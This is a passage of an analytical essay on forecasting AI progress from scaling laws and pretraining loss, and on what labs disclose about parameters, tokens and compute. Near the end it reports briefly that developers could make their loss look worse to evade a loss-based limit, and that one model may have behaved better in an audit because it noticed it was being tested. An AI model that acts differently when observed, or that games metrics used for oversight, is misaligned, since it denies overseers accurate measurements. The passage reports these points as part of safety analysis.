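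The requirement also fell by a factor of about 100 in the notebook. That drop moved the median by ten years because effective compute grows slowly by the middle of the century in the notebook's projection. A hundredfold increase over ten years is growth of only 1.6-fold a year. The same correction would matter much less to a forecaster who expected the threshold to be reached while effective compute was still growing quickly.

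### What the floor means

The Direct Approach could not have been built on the 2020 law, which has no irreducible loss. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, posted two months after the Chinchilla paper, plotted the two laws together and showed that they agree over a certain range and then separate. The 2020 curve falls towards zero, while the Chinchilla curve levels off at 1.69. With the post's formulas, the 2020 curve drops below 1.69 at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Gopher used. If a forecaster treated the whole loss as reducible, reaching 0.01 on the 2020 curve would take about 10⁶⁸ FLOP.

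A commenter on the post cited earlier research suggesting that further scaling can still help as the loss curve levels off. In that work, the loss approached a constant that reflected the unpredictability of the data, and models kept improving at other tasks, such as classification after further training, as it did so. Small reductions in loss can also matter in the Direct Approach, where reducing the gap between the loss and the constant from 0.02 to 0.01 barely changes the total loss but doubles the length of text that can pass as human.

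This makes the exact value of E very important, but nobody knows it precisely enough. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03, three times the gap in the last row of the compute table, so even a developer who measured a model's loss exactly could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold. Restoring the five excluded runs raises E to 1.89, and with those runs included, Convergence Analysis again got a much earlier forecast.

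Even if researchers measured E perfectly, there would be other reasons to doubt the approach. The Chinchilla formula describes web text, and Epoch assumes that it carries over to scientific papers. The calculation also assumes that only a fixed number of earlier words affect the next one. But a paper's argument can depend on a definition many pages back, and a single false step can ruin it while barely changing the average loss. The Direct Approach is useful for showing what would follow if imitation were the standard, but it depends too heavily on unmeasured quantities to predict when science will be automated.

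### Where abilities have appeared

A simpler method is to extrapolate from what models could do at each level of loss. Pachocki argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The losses OpenAI published broadly fit this view. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

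Outside observers report the same association. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, observes that loss still correlates well with perceived performance in real use. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, but loss can keep falling while it is above the floor.

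A forecaster needs to know in advance which loss goes with which ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected to OpenAI's chart on these grounds: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI matched the mathematical results to a loss of 0.76 after a model had produced them. Someone who predicted in 2023 that loss would reach 0.76 in 2026 would not have known that a model at that loss could produce new mathematics.

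The objection seems right, partly because loss is an average over every token. Most tokens in a file of computer code are easy to predict, but a few depend on understanding what the program is meant to do, and two models with similar average loss can differ on those few. For a particular test, researchers can often fit an S-shaped curve that relates loss on that test to accuracy, then use it to predict how a larger model will do. But they need results from weaker models to fit the curve, and there are none for a job that no model can yet do at all.

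OpenAI made its forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but it is hard to test because "transformative" could describe many different abilities. A prediction that a model with a loss of 0.69 would complete a named research project without help would be a much better test of whether loss can predict when models will reach a capability threshold.

### Models with the same loss and different scores

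The correlation is weakest when developers change what happens after pretraining. To compare models across many tests, Epoch AI combines their benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, as Epoch AI explains, puts them on one scale even when individual tests have reached their limits. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the figures from his article:

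| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The same happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. (The scores vary slightly between versions of the index. In one list from Epoch AI, o3 has 147.)

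Epoch found that the best score rose at a rate of 14 points per year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress at the frontier, at a time when pretraining loss contributed almost nothing.

On some individual tests the difference was even larger. François Chollet, co-founder of the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024) that models had taken four years to go from 0% on the first test, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o. An early version of o3 then scored 75.7%. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI had trained that version on the test's public examples, and it may have differed from the o3 released later. But a forecaster who had plotted ARC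 scores against pretraining loss would still have missed the jump.

Loss seems to order similarly post-trained models fairly well by score, but the order can reverse when their post-training differs. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 use, the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher.

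Pretraining loss depends only on a model's immediate guesses, made with no chance to work anything out first. Reasoning models write many intermediate tokens, but this does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's article. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting it use that knowledge. On this view, two developers could start from the same pretrained model and end up on opposite sides of a capability threshold.

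Capabilities can improve even when pretraining loss barely changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Yet Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting more from post-training. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have predicted little progress in those years.

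In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster, but the ECI trend did not change with it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, the same fall in loss corresponds to different capability gains in different generations of models, and forecasters cannot apply one generation's conversion rate to the next.

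### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress came without any improvement in loss. In a November 2026 study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusted for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a linear formula:

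ECI score = constant − b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of points that models gain each year at a fixed loss. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the period, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, which is good evidence that loss and post-training both matter. The results differed little across the three mixtures of web text, code and other material that Ivanov used, all newer than the models' training data. This weakens the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to OpenAI's chart, that recent models might look better only because developers train them on more code.

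The figure is still rough because the sample is small, with 19 models over 18 months. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine. Restricting the analysis to one laboratory could change the figure considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over time, including reinforcement learning and developers' skill at preparing for benchmarks. The 6.9 points describe all 19 models, while the 13.3 points describe only the best model at each date.

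Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer to closed models, especially if developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort elsewhere. Post-training might then advance faster with more resources, or it might stall without better pretrained models to work on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If those models are good enough, no revision to a pretraining law can change when that threshold is reached.

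If Ivanov's estimate is right, a revised scaling law has about half the effect it would have if loss were all that mattered. Of the 13.3 points a year, 6.4 came from lower loss. If a revision raises the loss a forecaster expects at a given date, post-training still adds points while pretraining catches up, so the delay is 6.4/13.3, or 48%, of what it would be from loss alone. The three-year delay calculated earlier for a threshold at a loss of 1.88 becomes about a year and a half. The interval of 35% to 75% for post-training's share gives a delay of nine months to two years. This assumes that the two kinds of progress add together, as they do in Ivanov's formula.

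### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

Chinchilla gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a developer also has to pay for inference, which is running the model once it has been trained. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that processes T tokens for users over its lifetime takes

6ND + 2NT

operations in total. Extra training text increases only the first term, while a smaller model reduces both. If T is large, it pays to train a smaller model on much more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends.

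The model that matches Gopher's loss with the least training compute has 47 billion parameters. The table shows the effect of making the model smaller and adding enough text to keep the same loss under the refitted formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total compute is lower than the 47-billion model's after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 billion | 0.9 trillion | 19 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | |
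| 23.5 billion | 2.2 trillion | 95 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 11.75 billion | 16 trillion | 1,350 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 trillion tokens |

Halving the model's size takes 26% more training compute and halves the compute needed for every token afterwards. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed 1.4 trillion tokens after training, which is less text than it was trained on. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size takes 4.5 times the training compute, which makes sense only if the model will be used very heavily.

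Developers have trained their smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 7B on 857. These choices are consistent with the Chinchilla law, because the developers used the same relationship between loss, parameters and text to minimise a different cost.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found another reason to train small models for longer. A model can attempt a problem many times, and if its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

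1 − (1 − p)^k

With a fixed inference budget, a smaller model can make more attempts because each one uses less compute. Each attempt is also less likely to succeed, so the best model size depends on how quickly p, the probability of success per attempt, falls as the model shrinks.

The team fitted scaling laws that include k to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 of these from Porian and colleagues and trained 21 more, all far past the usual ratio. They then compared the best of the overtrained models with the best compute-optimal ones, giving both groups the same training compute and the same inference budget. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks:

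| Task | Best overtrained model | Best compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

On this budget, the model with 37 million parameters gets about 27 attempts and the one with 901 million gets one. The 37-million model beats the 455-million model on LAMBADA, although the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss for it, about 3.1 compared with 2.8. The model that is worse at predicting text is therefore the better choice when each attempt takes little enough compute.

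The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters moved partway back towards Chinchilla's, probably because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. On one version of the science quiz SciQ, the overtrained model scored 66.8% and the compute-optimal model 57.6%.

Counting a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds makes sense only if something can pick out the correct answer. A program can do this for a formal proof or for code with good tests, but not for most advice or research plans. All the models were tiny, so the recommendation for budgets of up to 10²⁵ FLOP is an extrapolation. The argument from cost should hold at any scale, but the best amount of overtraining for a frontier model could be quite different.

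When developers overtrain a model, forecasters can no longer calculate its loss from training compute alone. For 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute-optimal formula predicts a lower loss than the 23.5-billion-parameter model in the earlier table reaches. That error is small, equivalent to about two months of growth at 3.6-fold a year, but it rises to 14 months for the 11.75-billion-parameter model. Forecasters could also underestimate what the smaller models can do, because the compute saved on each token can be used for longer reasoning or more attempts.

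## What laboratories publish and what they withhold

A forecaster can't calculate a model's loss from its compute without knowing how far the developer overtrained it, which requires both the parameter count (N) and the token count (D). Until 2022, the leading laboratories published both figures for their largest models. OpenAI and Google stopped in 2023, and when OpenAI and Anthropic released losses in late 2026, they included neither figure.

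### The open papers of 2020 to 2022

After Kaplan and colleagues published their law, OpenAI supplied a test of it at larger scale. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives the size, training tokens and compute of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It also charts loss against compute, with the fitted line

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

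Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Anyone could compare this exponent with the 0.050 found earlier and see that the trend had continued for two more orders of magnitude. But readers could hardly have found the mistake in the 2020 split from this paper, because OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens.

In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues published their method, their coefficients, three estimates of the best split between model size and training data, and the sizes of 50 models, but no table of losses. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore had to reconstruct the data from the paper's charts. The error in the third fit went uncorrected in print for two years. With a table of losses, any reader could have repeated the fit and found the error.

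PaLM, in April 2022, was the last flagship model for which Google published parameters, tokens and compute.

### GPT-4 and PaLM 2

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It does include one scaling result. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

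L(C) = a × C^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss. From this curve, shortly after the GPT-4 run began, it predicted the model's final loss on text from its internal codebase. The finished model landed almost exactly on the curve.

OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss from smaller runs is the best public evidence that a laboratory can predict a frontier model's loss. If OpenAI's exponent was close to the one implied by the refitted Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss fell about fivefold between the largest of the small runs and GPT-4. But a small error in predicted loss can correspond to a much larger error in compute. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, an error of 0.01 in loss corresponds to nearly a twofold error in compute under the refitted formula. OpenAI's success is therefore consistent with Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that equally good fits can disagree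 widely about the compute needed to reach a given loss.

OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the chart gives no absolute figure. Dividing C by a constant changes only a, so a reader could still estimate the exponent b and the floor c from the plotted points. But the formula doesn't contain N or D, so readers can't tell from it how OpenAI split its compute between them.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI charted the results for one group, where the prediction was accurate. The other predictions were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

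Two months later, Google's *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) did the opposite. It described a scaling study but not where PaLM 2 falls on the resulting curve. Google trained models at four compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which confirmed Chinchilla's result on different data. At the largest budget, the model with the lowest loss had about 9 billion parameters, but one with about 15 billion did slightly better on other tests. Google disclosed only that the largest version of PaLM 2 was much smaller than PaLM and took more compute to train.

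CNBC reported that month, citing internal documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Those figures fit Google's two statements. They imply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times PaLM's, and 11 tokens per parameter, about half the Chinchilla ratio. Outsiders can't tell whether Google chose that ratio because of its private scaling law or for another reason.

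Google's first report on Gemini, in December 2023, gives parameter counts only for the two smallest models, which run on phones. According to the report, Google chose the number of training tokens for its largest models using the Chinchilla method of Hoffmann and colleagues, and trained the smaller ones for much longer. So at least one leading laboratory was still using this method in late 2023, though it didn't publish the resulting token counts.

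### Scaling laws from open-weight laboratories

Most of the detailed scaling results since then have come from developers who let anyone download their models. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) gives the formulas that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used to choose model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size. DeepSeek fitted them to training runs of 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and used them to predict the losses of models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. It measured model size by operations per token rather than by number of parameters, which avoids having to decide which parameters to count.

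DeepSeek's most important result for forecasters is that the best split of compute between model size and training data depends on the text used for training. The table shows how fast the best model size grew with compute on three collections of text.

| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early collection | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek's later, cleaner collection | 0.524 | 0.476 |
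| OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 0.422 |

Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the first two exponents lead to models that differ in size by a factor of 2.3. DeepSeek's explanation for the different exponents is that better text justifies putting more of any extra compute into the model. A laboratory with better private text may therefore have a different scaling law from the published one, even if neither team made a mistake.

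In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP. Its law for the best number of tokens is

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta reports that, for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its scaling law recommends 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to the model it built. But the printed formula gives only 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget. An exponent of about 0.538 would give 16.55 trillion. As with the rounded β in the Chinchilla paper, an outsider who extrapolates from a published coefficient can get a very different answer from the developer's.

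Meta also predicted its model's accuracy on a science quiz in two steps. It used compute to predict the probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The forecast covered four orders of magnitude of compute and was slightly too low.

Later open-weight releases use designs that the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with about 1 trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so 6ND, with N as the 32 billion parameters used per token, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot also fitted a scaling law for sparsity and found that using one expert block in 48, rather than one in eight, cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.69. That saving equals about five months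 of growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, close to the half-year calculated for Chinchilla. Moonshot also published the loss at every step of the main run.

Even these developers usually keep the training text private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. It releases its OLMo models with their data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 of 2025 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the runs that outsiders can examine completely are much smaller than the largest ones.

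Researchers can at least measure loss themselves when a model's weights are downloadable. Ivanov did this for the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models and published the code, but left out the scraped test text for copyright reasons. Outsiders cannot measure the loss of OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. In the first edition, published in 2023, developers averaged 20% on data and 17% on compute. The third edition, published in December 2025, found that training data and training compute were still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average total score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. New indicators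 and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but scores on data and compute have stayed low through changes in both.

### Commercial and safety reasons for withholding

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives two reasons for its omissions, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important as models grew more powerful. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research as openly as it once did.

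Google's reported reasons were more clearly commercial. The Washington Post reported that Google's research head, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 that it would publish papers only after turning the work into products. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in the field. A better scaling law is this kind of research. If Chinchilla saved other developers half their compute, publishing it meant they could build dangerous systems sooner.

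Safety and commercial motives for secrecy are hard to separate, because withholding information can both slow the field and protect the company's lead. The safety argument is strongest for methods that a competitor could apply to its next training run, such as a better way of splitting compute between model size and training data. It is weaker for the parameter and token counts of a model that has been on sale for two years, although a competitor could still learn something from them about the developer's costs and methods. Copyright disputes give companies another reason to withhold details of their training text, as some of OpenAI's critics suggested in 2023.

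Neither motive rules out confidential disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to record the number of parameters and the compute used in training, and give these figures to the AI Office on request. The office can then check them, but because it has to protect trade secrets, the disclosure doesn't help outside forecasters.

### OpenAI's release of November 2026

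On November 22, 2026, OpenAI gave safety as a reason to publish. Pachocki wanted laboratories to use loss as a shared basis for limiting how fast AI advances, and he thought this mattered more than what competitors might learn.

OpenAI measured the loss of all 13 models on the same text from its own codebase, the kind of text it had used in 2023 to test its prediction for GPT-4. The loss starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model in the series, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. Mowshowitz observes that the loss, which had been flat through GPT-5.2, began falling again with GPT-5.3.

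All these losses are far below 1.82, the irreducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla formula. They don't contradict the formula, because that constant applies to web text split into tokens using DeepMind's method, and computer code is much easier to predict.

OpenAI acknowledged that the test text was small, which casts some doubt on the measurements. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict and the average loss per token rises. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.86 per old token, and an uncorrected chart would hide most of the improvement over GPT-4. If OpenAI did correct for the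 change, the two models were almost equally good at predicting this text.

### Anthropic's release of December 2026

On December 4, Kaplan responded "in kind" with a curve that runs from the first Claude model to three that Anthropic had not released. The table gives most of the curve's figures, as listed in an article by 机器之心. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but the table uses November, when Anthropic announced the model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

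| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
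| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A forecaster who follows only public releases can fall behind what laboratories have internally. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, but in September it already had an internal model that scored higher. By the end of November it had another that scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2.

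On the day of the release, McCandlish also gave a rough limit on compute, saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued that algorithms had improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, forecasts based on the physical compute of the largest training run are projecting a quantity that matters less each year.

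Anthropic had a policy reason to disclose this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic had been asking since June for 10²⁵. Both companies released figures that supported their positions on regulation, which helps explain why these figures became public and others didn't, though the figures may still be correct.

Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but objected to using it as a limit for three reasons. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which GPT-4o and o3 illustrate. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

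His second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or formatting the test text differently from the training text. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower a capability score, though, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it. The same objection applies to published figures, since outsiders can't check whether a laboratory measured every model in the same way. But neither company had much reason to inflate its losses before any limit existed.

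The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers less safe. He published some early evidence from an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Among four models that went through the same later training, the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed.

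### What both companies left out

Both companies published losses without the parameter and token counts needed to compare them with a scaling law. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The table compares what developers have disclosed about their flagship models since 2020.

| Release | N and D | Compute | Loss | Fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
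| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Charted | Loss against compute |
| Chinchilla (2022) | Yes | Yes | On public test texts | Full formula |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | No | Charted, on private code | Form only |
| PaLM 2 (2023) | No | "More than PaLM" | No | Best split, from small models |
| DeepSeek LLM (2024) | Yes | Yes | Charted | Best split |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes | Yes | On test questions | Best split |
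| OpenAI (November 2026) | No | No | 13 models, on private code | No |
| Anthropic (December 2026) | No | Upper limit for most 2026 models | Yes, on its own data | No |

The missing fitted scaling laws are probably the more serious omission. Each company must have trained many small models to plan its large ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A chart of those runs, even with compute shown only as a fraction of the flagship model's, would show whether loss still follows a smooth curve at the frontier and how steep that curve is.

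The two series can't be compared with each other either. According to Faisal, Kaplan noted that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI's loss fell by 26% from GPT-3.5 to its internal model, and Anthropic's fell by 28% from Claude 1 to its own internal model. Using percentages removes the difference in units but not the difference in test texts, and a text with more unpredictable material will show a smaller percentage fall for the same improvement.

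Mowshowitz had called on Google to publish its losses as well. If every laboratory measured its models' losses on the same public text after collecting their training data, the losses could be compared without revealing anyone's parameter or token counts.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR has seen much more than either company has published. Anthropic gave it internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR used the data, and interviews with staff, to study how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

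In return, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could share its main conclusions freely, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Withholding it serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial position. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

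Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Readers can partly check the first finding, because the published version includes capability scores for some internal models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Including the more recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

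The finding about bottlenecks is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis. A shortage of compute or text, or a flattening scaling curve, would be the kind of bottleneck that matters most to a forecaster. METR's conclusion still has some value because its assessors saw evidence that nobody else outside the company has seen. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

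According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted version contained Anthropic's pretraining losses, though Calvin said he had no private information. Anthropic published its loss curve four days after Mowshowitz reported this. If Calvin was right, Anthropic had redacted those figures as too useful to competitors only a month before releasing them.

Anthropic has also begun to publish other internal measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. The last of these could help forecasters judge how much compute goes into pretraining, although it doesn't show the size of any single run. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of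 its own risk assessment staff, so they can verify such figures.

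## What outsiders can and cannot infer

Forecasters without METR's access work from release dates, benchmark scores and rough estimates of training compute. They can see how much models have improved, but to estimate how much of that came from algorithms, they subtract what the extra compute should have contributed and treat the remainder as algorithmic progress. If they overestimate the extra compute, they therefore underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. The remainder also combines the effects of better text, better architectures and a better split between parameters and tokens. Several different histories can fit the same observations equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem.

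### Two histories of the same yearly gain

If models improve each year as much as they would from a ninefold increase in compute, compute may be growing threefold a year, with algorithms contributing another factor of three. Or compute may be growing 5.3-fold, with algorithms contributing a factor of only 1.7 (5.3 × 1.7 is also about nine).

For a threshold 1,000 times away in effective compute, the two histories give the same date until compute growth changes:

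| | Compute 3×, algorithms 3× | Compute 5.3×, algorithms 1.7× |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Compute growth falls to 1.5-fold | 4.6 years | 7.4 years |

A forecaster could misunderstand the history and still predict well for years, then be off by almost three years once developers run short of money, chips or electricity.

After four years, the compute used by the largest runs has grown 81-fold in one history and about 790-fold in the other. An estimate of the latest run's compute accurate to within a factor of three would usually be enough to tell them apart.

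### Three recipes for the same loss

Even if outsiders knew a model's training compute exactly, they could not tell from it how the developer had improved the model. For example, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher. With the same compute, a developer could lower that to 1.978 by using the best split between parameters and training tokens, which has about 67 billion parameters instead of 280 billion. A developer who kept Gopher's split could reach the same loss with text that was 1.6 times as useful per token, or with an architecture that made each parameter as useful as five.

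| Recipe at Gopher's budget | Loss | Loss at 100 times the compute | Compute the developer could still save by correcting the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1.978 | 1.888 | None |
| Old split, better text | 1.978 | 1.887 | 1.6-fold |
| Old split, better architecture | 1.978 | 1.887 | 5-fold |

The third column assumes that each developer makes both the model and the training set ten times larger. The losses stay within about 0.001 of each other, so outsiders couldn't learn which recipe a developer had used by waiting for bigger models. But the developer with the better architecture could still cut its compute fivefold by correcting the split between model size and data, which is equivalent to 15 months of growth at 3.6-fold a year. The other developer has already made that correction and can gain nothing more from it.

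Outsiders could tell from the parameter count alone which developer had changed how it split compute between model size and training data. Finding out whether a model improved because of better training text or a better architecture requires an experiment, such as training the new architecture on the old text.

### Estimating compute from chips and time

Epoch AI keeps the most widely used public estimates of training compute. When a developer publishes parameters and tokens, the estimate is simply 6ND. Otherwise Epoch can work from the hardware:

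C = chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually between 30% and 50%.

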